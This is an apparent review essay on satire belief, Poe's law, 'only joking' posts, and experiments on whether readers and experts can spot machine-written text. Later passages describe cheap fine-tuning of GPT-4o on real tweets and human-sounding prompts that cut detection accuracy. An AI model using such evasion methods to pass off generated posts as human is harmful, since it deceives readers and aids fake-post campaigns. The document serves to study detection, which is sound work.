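Stories about fooled readers don't show how many people come to believe something false because of satire. Poulsen, Bond and Garrett studied this in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (2023), using an American survey panel that began with 1,204 people in 2019. They questioned the panel twelve times, every two weeks for six months. Each time, they picked the false political stories that had drawn the most likes, shares and comments on Facebook, and summarised a claim from each in a plain sentence. Of the 120 false claims, 48 came from satirical sites such as *The Onion* and the conservative *Babylon Bee*. The analysis covers only 480 people, because the researchers left out anyone who was neither a Democrat nor a Republican and anyone with important answers missing.

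On average, 7% of participants called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for other false claims. Across individual claims, the share ranged from under 3% to about 16% for satire and about 20% for the rest. Some of these answers probably weren't sincere. In a similar survey after the 2020 election, an average of 4% of people called false statements that the researchers had invented "definitely true", perhaps to cheer for their party. If that 4% is a fair estimate of the noise, only about 3% of participants firmly believed the average satirical claim, though the share was much higher for a few claims. Participants also rated satirical claims as only slightly less true than the other false claims, with averages of 2.35 and 2.41 on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

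Democrats rejected false claims more often than Republicans did, but the gap was about 0.22 points smaller for satire than for other falsehoods. Individual claims could still divide the parties sharply. Poulsen and colleagues report that 20% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats were certain that Representative Ilhan Omar, a Democrat, had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act, a claim from the *Babylon Bee*. *Too many people think satirical news is real* (Ohio State University, 2019), an article by the same team, reports that eight of the 23 claims from the *Bee* were each firmly believed by at least 15% of Republicans. Democrats believed claims from *The Onion* more often than Republicans did, and almost one Democrat in eight was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

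In the full analysis, participants were on average especially good at rejecting satirical claims that favoured their own side, although they tended to believe other falsehoods that did. Poulsen and colleagues suggest that people find jokes at their opponents' expense funnier, and so dismiss them more readily as jokes. The Omar claim would then be an exception. Participants were also more likely to believe claims from stories with more activity on Facebook, particularly satirical stories, but the data can't show whether popularity made the claims more believable or believable claims became popular.

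Participants in the survey read the researchers' summaries rather than the satire itself, without the headline, picture or site name. A writer in the Washington Examiner (2019), defending the *Babylon Bee*, objected that the rewording had removed the joke and so guaranteed the result. One of the site's headlines had CNN announcing that "God Allowed The Mueller Report To Test Our Unshakable Faith In Collusion". In the survey, this became a statement that the CNN anchor Anderson Cooper had called his belief in collusion between Trump and Russia unshakable. The headline is funny because a news channel is talking like a religious congregation, and the summary leaves that out.

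The objection is a good one if the survey was meant to show that people can't recognise satire, but Poulsen and colleagues say explicitly that they were studying belief in the claims. They concede that their more plausible wording may have inflated that belief. The survey includes people who heard a false claim without the joke, for example from a friend who took the headline literally, and people who had never met the claim but found it likely. According to another summary, most Americans wanted the media to apologise for their coverage of collusion, and anyone who was angry with the media might have agreed with that without having seen the *Bee*'s article. The 7% is therefore not the share of readers who mistake satire for news, despite what the title of the team's 2019 article suggests.

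### Recognising satire directly

West and Horvitz (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Satire*, showed people the actual headlines. They built an online game in which players changed as few words as possible to turn a headline from *The Onion* into one that could pass as serious news. Other players rated how likely the results were to be real. To keep the raters honest, the game also gave them unaltered headlines from *The Onion* and from nine major news sites, and awarded points for judging these correctly. The ratings of the unaltered headlines show how well players could recognise satire:

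| Players' ratings | Satirical headlines | Serious headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "serious" | 8% | 57% |
| Evenly split | 27% | 33% |
| Mostly "satirical" | 65% | 10% |

Players consistently mistook 8% of the satirical headlines for serious ones, including "Baltimore looking for safer city to host Super Bowl parade", and 10% of the serious headlines for satire, including one about the return of Schlitz beer and its nostalgic drinkers.

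Most headlines had only two ratings, so "consistently" usually means that two players agreed. Two players guessing at random would both be wrong on 25% of headlines, so the real players did far better than chance. But the 8% and 10% exclude headlines on which players disagreed. If every headline had exactly two ratings, one player in each split pair was wrong, and individual players would have recognised about 78% of the satire while wrongly suspecting about 26% of the serious news. That gives a d′ of about 1.4, a little below the 1.6 that readers achieved on the sarcastic tweets in the *iSarcasm* study. People can also recognise satire in longer texts without help from famous names. In *SaRoCo* (2021), ten casual readers judged Romanian news articles with the names of people and places removed, and they far outperformed the software of the time.

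These results show that readers can sometimes tell satire from serious writing, but they don't settle whether readers can do so with extreme opinions, because headlines contain a clue that opinions often lack. West and Horvitz examined 254 satirical headlines that players had made serious by changing a single phrase, and found that 64% of the originals set something possible against something impossible. For example, "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" becomes an ordinary headline when a singer's name replaces "God". Readers can recognize the original as a joke because they know the event can't have happened. With an opinion, they have to decide whether anybody could hold it, and somebody may well hold a view they find absurd.

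Software that works only from the words has the same difficulty. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a program for detecting misinformation, notes that satire and misinformation share many features, including emotional language, villains and claims that nobody could disprove. The program can flag an ironic text as uncertain, but it can't tell irony from misinformation when the other warning signs are also present. According to the paper, this limit applies to any method that lacks access to the author's intent or the wider context. Human readers may know some of that context, such as who runs a site, what a politician normally says, or what members of a movement believe.

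Poe's law also doesn't cover the opposite mistake, in which readers take sincere extremism for a performance. Some American military bloggers made this mistake about the Westboro Baptist Church, whose members picket soldiers' funerals because they believe God is punishing the United States for tolerating homosexuality. According to research that Aikin cites, the bloggers thought the church's leader was an anti-war protester exaggerating his religious views for political effect.

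Research on false news suggests that too much doubt may be a more common error than too much belief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles reporting experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. The false stories had been debunked by fact-checkers and were not satire, so the experiments don't show how often people misjudge parody. But if readers are as suspicious of strange opinions, they will sometimes dismiss sincere ones.

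### The two audiences of Stephen Colbert

A reader can recognise a joke without knowing what the joker thinks. From 2005 to 2014, the comedian Stephen Colbert hosted *The Colbert Report* as a conservative television pundit, a character he rarely dropped. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 American students a three-minute clip in which he introduced the radio host Amy Goodman as a "super liberal lefty" and argued with her about the reporting of the Iraq war. The students then judged how funny he was, what his own politics were, and whether he meant what he said.

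The more conservative the students were, the more they agreed that Colbert was only pretending to joke and meant what he said about liberals. Conservative students were also more likely to think that he was conservative and disliked liberal ideas. Liberal students more often thought he was using satire and wasn't serious. The two groups didn't differ detectably in how funny they found him.

Press reports took this to mean that conservatives hadn't noticed the comedy, but LaMarre said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire* that they knew Colbert was parodying a conservative and thought his real target was liberals. Maggie Gallagher, who led a campaign against same-sex marriage, read him this way after he mocked one of her group's advertisements. She called him a "double agent" who was "pretending to pretend to be a conservative" to fool Hollywood.

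Political ideology had a modest effect. It explained about 6% of the differences in whether students thought Colbert meant what he said, after the researchers controlled for sex, age, party and how often the students watched the show. The study also used only one clip of one comedian, whose words taken literally flattered conservatives, so it couldn't test whether liberals would make the same mistake. To show that people in general see what they want to see, researchers would also need a conservative comedian playing an equally convincing liberal, and LaMarre said she hadn't found one.

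The students' answers still show why it isn't enough to ask whether a post is parody or sincere. A reader can correctly recognize a performance but be wrong about the performer's real opinions. She often has even less to go on with a stranger's post than the students had with Colbert, whose show many of them watched regularly.

### "Only joking"

LaMarre compared the conservative reading of Colbert to what happens when somebody makes a cutting remark, smiles and adds "I'm just kidding", and everybody in the room wonders whether he was. People who hold extreme views can create this doubt deliberately. Users of the forum 4chan, for example, promoted the OK hand gesture as a white-power symbol while keeping it unclear whether they were serious. If a person posts something like this without a tone marker, sympathisers will take it as sincere, and he can tell any critics who object that they missed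 the joke.

"I was only joking" works as a defence partly because it is vague about what the writer is denying. Suppose a man posts that the members of some religion should all be put on a boat and sent away, and then says he was joking. He may truthfully mean that he doesn't want them sent away, but still despise the religion and want his readers to despise it too. On most accounts of irony, a speaker who doesn't mean the literal words is still expressing an attitude, so a joke about a policy can express serious contempt for the people it would affect.

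When a post makes people angry, its writer has a reason to say he was joking even if he meant it. A writer who wasn't joking is almost as likely to say this as one who was, so it should hardly change a reader's mind. A winking face in the original post is slightly better evidence, because the writer added it before he knew how people would react, but it is also easy to add to a sincere post.

Some writers may also lose track of what they believe. *The New York Times* wrote in 2018 about "irony poisoning", in which people who repeat extreme statements as jokes gradually come to believe them. Its example was Dirk Denkhaus, a German who had exchanged racist memes and Nazi greetings online before he tried to set fire to a house where refugees lived. A single case can't show that the jokes changed him, since he may have held racist views all along and used the jokes to express them. But if such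 a change does happen, a writer's claim to be only joking could be honest at first and later become false.

People who label hate speech for research have to judge whether a post is sincere without being able to question the writer. *A Review of Challenges in Machine Learning based Automated Hate Speech Detection* (2022) lists the writer's intention among the hardest things for them to determine. A sentence with no hateful words can still be hateful to anyone who knows the history behind it, and labellers from different regions and backgrounds often disagree. The review also counts praise for people who spread hate speech as hate speech, which suggests looking beyond the disputed post. If someone makes the same joke every week, always about the same religion, and applauds others who say it in earnest, that record is better evidence of what they think than their claim to be joking.

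## Can ordinary readers tell machine-written text from human writing?

Readers who doubt that a post is sincere can often look up what else its author has said. This helps less when they doubt that a person wrote it, because a model may have written the author's other posts too. In most experiments on detecting machine-written text, readers see only the text itself.

### The first experiments

Readers could recognize text from early language models because it rambled. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readers still noticed a difference as the models improved. It compared two OpenAI models, GPT-2 (2019) and its much larger successor GPT-3 (2020). Each of 780 paid participants read five stories, news articles or recipes of at least 100 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Participants who compared GPT-2's texts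 with human ones were right 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than guessing. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%.

Readers didn't seem to notice that the task had become harder. With either model, they chose "definitely" rather than "possibly" for about half of their answers. When they explained their answers, they mentioned spelling, grammar and style far more often than content. Their reasons also contradicted each other, with some readers taking a spelling mistake as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine.

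Clark and colleagues then briefly trained 1,170 new readers. Some got written advice, some practised on three texts and saw the answers, and some compared human and machine texts side by side. The highest accuracy was 55%. Only practising on texts significantly improved accuracy overall, and it helped most with stories, perhaps because readers learned that a machine could write one.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, identified the mistakes readers had in common. They trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on real profiles from the rental site Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru.com. They mixed the models' profiles with real ones and showed them to 4,000 people in three experiments. Readers distinguished the two with 50% to 52% accuracy. They did no better when the researchers offered money for good scores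 or told them after each answer whether it was right.

If these readers had simply been guessing, they would have agreed with each other only by chance. They agreed slightly more than that, which suggests that they shared some mistaken rules of thumb. To find these, the researchers compared the features of each profile with the readers' verdicts and with its true origin:

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it for | What it really indicated |
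|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns, family topics | A sign of a person | Neither |
| Grammatical mistakes | A sign of a machine | A person |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | A sign of a machine | A person |
| Repetition, nonsense | A sign of a machine | A machine |

Readers took the word "I" or a mention of family as a sign that a person had written a profile, but a model trained on real profiles reproduces such details because real profiles are full of them. The same mistake would lead readers to trust the post about the cancelled flight, since it is a personal story told in the first person.

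People could see the useful signs when asked about them. The researchers asked 1,300 other participants whether profiles were repetitive, nonsensical or ungrammatical, without asking who wrote them. Classifying a profile as machine-written if at least a third of its raters found it repetitive or nonsensical gave the right answer 58.8% of the time. Readers who judged authorship directly lost this small advantage because they also relied on misleading signs.

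Each rule of thumb had only a small effect, and a program given a profile's features could predict just 58% of readers' verdicts. But when the researchers used such programs to pick the machine-written profiles most likely to pass as human, new readers called 65.7% of them human, compared with only 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

### Two papers with the same readers

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now very old. Two papers from 2026 tested somewhat newer models on news, and the papers could easily be mistaken for independent confirmations of the same result.

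*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people on a website called JudgeGPT. Participants used one slider to judge whether a person or a machine had written a news item, and another to judge whether it was genuine or fake. The paper lists six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the smaller Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, which anybody can download. Human and machine items received almost the same average score for authorship, and no model was significantly easier to spot than the others.

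The researchers conclude that people cannot tell machine-written text from human writing, but the study's design makes this hard to establish. About 98% of the items were machine-written, because the researchers mainly wanted to compare models with one another. If the judgements followed the same proportion, only about 46 of them concerned human writing, so the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

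The other paper, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, August 2026), divided the machine-written items into truthful and fake ones. Readers correctly attributed 44.6% of the truthful items and 58.6% of the fake ones to a machine. They were right more often when they took longer than 34 seconds (56.4%) than when they answered faster (47.8%).

One explanation is that people suspect a machine when a story sounds false. They would then be confusing falsehood with machine authorship, since people also invent news and a model can summarise a true story. But these percentages are hit rates, so a reader who answered "machine" every time would score 100% on both kinds of item. To tell whether readers really recognised fake machine-written stories more easily, we would also need to know how often they suspected a machine when a person had written a fake story, and there were too few human-written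 items to say much about this.

The two papers are not independent, because they have the same authors, use the same platform and cite the same archived dataset. Their statistics also overlap. The August paper's table of scores for six models adds up to 2,355 judgements. The published degrees of freedom imply that the earlier paper's six-model comparison used the same number, although that paper gives its total as only 2,318. The August table also includes Phi-3-mini and leaves out GPT-4.

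The papers' findings also differ on who does well. In the first, people who said they were familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately (a correlation of .35). In the second, such people were more suspicious but hardly more accurate (a correlation below .12). The slider scales are also reversed, with low scores meaning "machine" in one paper and "human-like" in the other. It seems best to treat the two papers as a single set of data and not to rely much on its exact figures.

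### Slightly better than guessing

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts in ten genres, half of them machine-written. After removing poor-quality responses, they found that about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgements were correct. Readers found structured, factual genres easier to judge than complex ones, and some models were easier to recognise than others. Practice during the experiment made almost no difference.

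The researchers also ran two detection programs, which reached 88% accuracy on the same texts. This shows that the texts contained much more evidence than the readers used. Schnell's perfect judge would have been wrong on little more than 12% of them at most, while the readers were wrong about 41% of the time.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much. In an experiment described in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), Fiedler and Döpke (2025) showed 63 university lecturers excerpts resembling German theses. The lecturers recognised 57% of the machine-written excerpts and 64% of the human ones. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested 69 people with machine-learning expertise, all of whom had used language models. They were confident in their answers but couldn't reliably tell which abstracts of machine-learning papers a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had written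 or edited.

### LinkedIn posts that a model had rewritten

Most of these experiments compared human writing with text a model had written from scratch. Many people instead draft a post themselves and ask a chatbot to improve it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) studied how readers judge these AI-altered posts.

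The researchers first searched 837,989 logged ChatGPT conversations for people who wanted an existing social media post rewritten. Their strict filter found only 53, but these showed what such requests look like. Next, they took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020, too early for ChatGPT to have touched them. They had two models rewrite each post: Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, and Gemma3:4b, a small one that ran on their own computer. Each model worked from four different instructions:

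- refine the post
- refine it to fit LinkedIn
- refine it to fit LinkedIn without sounding like AI
- refine it to fit LinkedIn and add one new idea.

This produced 48 altered posts. On average, they had 42% more words than the originals and nearly twice as many paragraphs.

The 214 participants all used LinkedIn at least once a month. Each read one original post and altered versions of three others. They first rated how trustworthy and transparent the posts seemed, without being told that AI had anything to do with the study. Only then did they judge whether a human had written each post entirely without AI:

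| | "AI" | "Human" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 642 judgements of AI-altered posts | 276 (43.0%) | 275 (42.8%) | 91 (14.2%) |
| 214 judgements of human posts | 48 (22.4%) | 144 (67.3%) | 22 (10.3%) |

Readers correctly identified 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the altered ones. Joos and colleagues describe this as near chance, because 49.1% of all answers were correct. That figure understates how well readers did, because it counts "don't know" as a wrong answer and depends heavily on the mix of posts. Three-quarters of the posts were altered, so anyone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%.

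Comparing the two rows shows that readers suspected an altered post about twice as often as a human one, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6, well below the 1.6 that readers of sarcastic tweets achieved in the *iSarcasm* study. They also suspected AI in more than a fifth of their judgements of human posts, all written before ChatGPT existed.

### How much an "AI" verdict is worth

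Readers said "AI" for 43.0% of AI-altered posts and 22.4% of human posts, so they were about 1.9 times as likely to say it of an altered post (the likelihood ratio). If one in ten posts on a forum is altered, an "AI" verdict raises the probability that a given post is altered from 10% to about 18%. If half are altered, it raises the probability from 50% to 66%. A "human" verdict is even weaker evidence, lowering the probability from 50% only to 39%.

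The ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, even if all 856 judgements were independent. The real uncertainty is greater, because each person made several judgements and there were only six human posts, some much easier to judge than others.

The same calculation works for several of the other experiments:

| Texts | Machine texts suspected | Human texts suspected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
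| Stories, news and recipes, GPT-2 (Clark and colleagues) | 48% | 32% | 1.5 |
| Stories, news and recipes, GPT-3 (Clark and colleagues) | 36% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Online profiles, GPT-2 and GPT-3 (Jakesch and colleagues) | 48% | 45% | 1.1 |
| Thesis excerpts, read by lecturers (*Is it Cake or is it AI?*) | 57% | 36% | 1.6 |
| AI-altered LinkedIn posts (Joos and colleagues) | 43% | 22% | 1.9 |

Some of these rates are approximate because they were calculated from published averages. Jakesch and colleagues counted "not sure" as suspicion. Counting "don't know" the same way for the LinkedIn posts would lower their ratio to about 1.7. If the TURING readers were equally accurate on human and machine texts, their ratio would be about 1.4.

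In each of these experiments, a single ordinary reader's suspicion less than doubled the odds that a text was machine-written. The ratios are higher in the later experiments, but this doesn't show that people have become better at spotting machine-written text, because the texts, models and readers also differed.

The LinkedIn readers identified 48.9% of the posts that Claude had altered and 37.2% of those that Gemma had altered. Claude's were easier to spot whichever instruction the models were given. How closely an altered post resembled the original made no difference to how often readers spotted it, which makes sense because they never saw the two side by side and could only go by the style of the finished text.

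Asking the models not to sound like AI didn't make their posts harder to identify. Readers identified 44.6% of these posts, compared with 41.1% when the models were told only to make the post fit LinkedIn. Joos and colleagues write that the request backfired, but with about 160 judgements for each instruction, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether altered posts seem less trustworthy

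Average trust hardly differed between altered and unaltered posts, although Joos and colleagues had expected readers to trust the altered posts more because the models would make them clearer. On a five-point scale, altered posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.013 points higher for transparency. The confidence intervals allow a true difference of up to about 0.14 points in either direction, so any average effect was probably very small.

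The model and the instruction did affect readers' ratings. Readers rated Claude's versions 0.18 points more trustworthy than Gemma's. They also rated posts to which a model had added a new idea 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness, and 0.24 points higher for transparency, than posts it had only refined. Transparency included how clear it was what the information in a post was based on. Readers couldn't see that part of the content in the posts with added ideas wasn't based on anything the original author had written.

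Only one of the eight combinations of model and instruction, Claude with the added idea, scored significantly higher than the human posts on both scales. That is too little evidence to conclude that inventing material generally makes a post more credible than the original.

Altering a post probably made so little difference on average for two reasons. Nearly all participants (96%) said they had judged the posts by their content, while the models had mostly changed length and layout. Also, nobody had yet asked them to think about AI. Those who said afterwards that they had considered whether a post sounded like AI tended to rate the altered posts lower, but the correlation was weak (about −.18). So the experiment shows how readers treat rewritten posts when they don't know about the rewriting, but not whether they would mind if they found out.

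### The assumption that a person wrote it

People seem to assume that a human wrote what they are reading unless something makes them think about AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested this by asking 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from Alex. The email thanked a friend, applied for a job or gave a colleague feedback, and ChatGPT wrote every version. One group learned nothing about how the email was written. The other groups were told that Alex wrote all of it, that a chatbot wrote all of it, or that it could be either.

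Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. The researchers combined the ratings into a score on which zero is roughly average:

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

The people who knew nothing about the email's origin liked Alex as much as those who believed Alex had written it. If they had suspected a chatbot even some of the time, their average rating of Alex should have been lower.

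The participants who were told that either Alex or a chatbot could have written the text provide a rough estimate of how likely people think AI use is once somebody mentions it. Zhu and Molnar assume that these participants weighed the two possibilities, so their impression falls between those of the two groups who were told which one wrote it. Those two groups differed by 1.33 points, and the uncertain group was 0.26 points from the "Alex wrote it" group, which implies that they put the chance of a chatbot at about 19%. This estimate depends on people averaging their impressions in that way, which nobody has checked directly.

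In the previous two weeks, 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else. A second experiment seven months later, with 654 people, included a social media post about an internship. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that it had the same result, and that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more suspicious than others.

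It is less clear whether readers consider AI and dismiss it or never think of it. The 0.30-point drop when the researchers merely mentioned the possibility suggests that many hadn't thought of it. In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Jeff Hancock, who worked on the profile experiments, compares this to how people respond to lies. People are bad at spotting lies partly because they believe others by default.

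The same tendency appears, more weakly, even when researchers ask people directly who wrote a text. In the GPT-3 experiment, about two-thirds of all answers were "human", although only half the texts were. For the LinkedIn posts, 56% of readers' definite answers were "human", although three-quarters of the posts were altered. Somebody scrolling through a feed isn't asked who wrote each post, so they will probably recognise even fewer machine-written posts than these participants did.

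Even when a reader suspects that AI was involved in a post, "human" can still be the better guess. With a likelihood ratio of 1.9, a post that makes a reader suspicious is more likely to be altered than not only if altered posts make up more than about 34% of the total. The suspicion still matters if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A reader about to send money to a stranger might reasonably act on a small chance that a machine wrote the appeal, while a moderator about to ban someone should want far more evidence.

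### Why short posts are harder

A long text can contain many weak clues that add up. Suppose each sentence in a machine-written text carries a clue with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the clues are independent, the ratios multiply, so three sentences give a ratio of 1.7 and twenty give one of 38. Real sentences aren't independent, since a writer who is formal in one will probably be formal in the next, so the evidence grows more slowly. But a three-sentence post can't contain much evidence, and it has little room for repetition, which was one of the few useful signs in the profile experiments.

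Even with a longer text, readers have to use the right clues. The texts in Clark and colleagues' study had at least 100 words, several times the length of the airport post, and readers still couldn't recognise GPT-3's writing.

Images can give readers extra evidence. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), people judging social media posts had a d′ (a measure of how well they could tell two categories apart) of 0.87 for text-only posts and 2.83 for posts that also had images. Readers often became suspicious when the image didn't match the text.

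Social media posts are also informal and varied, so it is hard to say what a normal one looks like. An ordinary chatbot often exaggerates the style. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked GPT-4o for tweets on controversial subjects such as Brexit and abortion. Its tweets were longer than real ones, had far more emojis and contained fewer links and mentions of other users.

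These differences are easy to remove. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on 2,000 real tweets on random subjects. Afterwards its tweets were close to human ones in length and number of emojis. In an experiment with 250 readers, accuracy on the fine-tuned model's tweets was 54%. Fine-tuning each model in the study took between ten minutes and three hours and cost at most $26, so anyone running a campaign of fake posts could afford it.

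### How old the models are

Many of these experiments used models that few people would choose today. GPT-2 and GPT-3 date from 2019 and 2020, and the models in the JudgeGPT papers date from 2022 to 2024. Dawkins and colleagues used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the Llama model that wrote the research abstracts is also from 2024. The newest model named in any of these experiments is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones, including Claude Fable 5.2.

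Newer models aren't necessarily harder to recognise. Readers found GPT-3's text harder to recognise than GPT-2's, but on LinkedIn they recognised Claude's posts more often than those of the much smaller Gemma. Joos and colleagues suggest that Claude's polished style may have become familiar to readers. If so, a model can write better and still be easier to spot, at least until its makers or users change the style.

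A good judge can also detect text written by the latest models. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2, can now identify machine-written text about as well as specialised detection programs. Some people can do it too. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators working across nine languages averaged 87.6% accuracy.

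## Who can recognise machine-written text, and what do they notice?

Ordinary readers rarely do much better than guessing when they judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but a few people are almost always right. The best-studied of them edit and write for a living and often use language models in that work.

### Five editors and 300 articles

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 English non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. They gave a language model each article's title, subtitle and approximate length, and had it write its own version. Paid annotators then read the 300 articles one at a time, without their titles. They decided whether a person or a machine had written each one, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their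 decision in a paragraph.

In one study, the first five annotators all read the same 60 articles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the annotators either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles but also about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance, yet their confidence averaged 4.0 out of 5. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, classified 58 of the 60 correctly.

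Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth annotator. They found ten who had a background in writing or editing and often used language models, and tested them on five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five passed, and four of those then judged at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly. These four and the original editor became the study's "experts". The researchers never trained them or told them which answers were wrong.

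The experts judged four more sets of 60 articles. The machine-written half came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one set and from GPT-4o, with its wording paraphrased, in another. For the last two sets, the researchers used o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to sound human. These are the scores for all 300 articles:

| | Machine-written articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
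|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Annotator 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Annotator 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Annotator 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 95.7% |
| Annotator 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 99.7% |

The scores on the first 60 articles partly reflect selection, since only people who scored at least 90% could become experts. The other 240 articles were a fresh test, and the experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of them.

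On average, an expert was about 15 times as likely to suspect a machine-written article as a human one, compared with 1.9 times for readers of LinkedIn posts. If one text in ten is machine-written, a text that an expert suspects has about a 63% chance of being machine-written, compared with 18% for one that a LinkedIn reader suspects.

Even experts can fail badly when a model changes its style. Annotator 3 caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those it wrote to sound human. This annotator had come to rely on contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them freely. Annotator 2, who relied heavily on typical chatbot words and had never used Claude, wrongly labelled 30% of the human-written articles in the Claude set as machine-written.

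### What the experts noticed

Russell and colleagues sorted the experts' explanations into categories, with GPT-4o doing most of the sorting. These were the most common:

| Clue | Explanations that mention it | What the experts looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Words that models overuse, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Repeated patterns, such as "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three things |
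| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Almost perfect grammar, where people make small mistakes |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, predictable writing with no surprises or jokes |
| Quotations | 22% | Quoted speakers who all sound as formal as the article |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

The percentages include explanations of wrong answers and of why an article seemed human. They are based on what the experts said they noticed, which may not be everything that influenced their judgments.

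The less experienced annotators looked at vocabulary and grammar too, but drew the wrong conclusions. The experts knew which words models overuse, while the less experienced annotators took any fancy word as a sign of a machine. They also expected people to write more correctly than machines, the same mistake that readers of online profiles made in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues. And they flagged many ordinary news articles because they attributed neutral writing to machines.

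Each expert had favourite clues. Only Annotator 1 noticed the names of the people in the articles, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone called Emily or Sarah. Annotator 4 looked at how an article flowed and why it included particular details, and Annotator 5 considered whether the quotations sounded like real speech. Several experts pointed out that journalists use "says" repeatedly, while models tend to use "notes" or "explains".

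Paraphrasing didn't remove the typical vocabulary. The experts mentioned it in 88% of their explanations for the paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for GPT-4o's unaltered ones, perhaps because GPT-4o had done the paraphrasing and added more of the words it tends to use. People use these words too. When the experts wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had written something like "delve" or "crucial".

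Most of these clues need a longer text to appear. The post about the cancelled flight has 27 words, no quotations and no named people. An expert might notice that it ends with a neat general lesson, as machine-written articles often do, but human motivational posts do this too.

### Nineteen specialists in nine languages

The 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* were all students or researchers in language technology who had experience with machine-written text, and they judged texts in their native languages. The study left out ordinary readers in order to measure how well people can do at best. The texts came from 16 datasets, which included news, essays, answers to questions, Wikipedia articles and tweets. In most tests, an annotator saw a human text next to a machine-written one and had to say which was which.

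Accuracy averaged 87.6% but varied widely between datasets. One annotator was right about all 300 pairs of Russian news articles, and another about 99.8% of reviews of English research papers. An annotator comparing Vietnamese Wikipedia articles was right only 50.7% of the time, possibly because models have learned from so much Wikipedia text that they imitate it well. Many datasets had only one annotator, so some of the variation may come from differences between annotators rather than texts.

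The worst result came from the texts most like ordinary posts. One annotator judged 900 short tweets in four Arabic dialects, one at a time, and was right about 50.1% of them. Two-thirds of the tweets were machine-written, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%. The published figures for each dialect imply that the annotator labelled 43% of the machine-written tweets and 36% of the human ones as machine-written, a ratio of 1.2. The annotator was a specialist but did no better than the ordinary readers in the previous section.

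Across the datasets, the annotators noticed three main differences in content and style:

- **Concreteness.** People gave exact numbers, dates, places and names, while models tended to stay general.
- **Cultural nuance.** Human texts in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Japanese reflected local customs and religion, which the models mostly missed.
- **Diversity.** People's texts varied a lot in length, structure and mood. Models kept returning to the same structure and a neutral or cheerful tone.

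The annotators also noticed that models used more headings and bullet points. This clue may be less reliable, because human texts can lose their formatting when researchers collect them.

The researchers then asked the annotators to write new prompts that explained these differences. The annotators thought the resulting texts removed the differences completely or partly in about half the cases. When they repeated the detection test on 13 of the datasets, their accuracy fell on every one, and the average dropped to 72.5%. The new texts were more specific but still weak in cultural detail and variety. The new Arabic tweets, for example, described everyday feelings more convincingly but often ended with irrelevant hashtags or sounded inappropriately optimistic.

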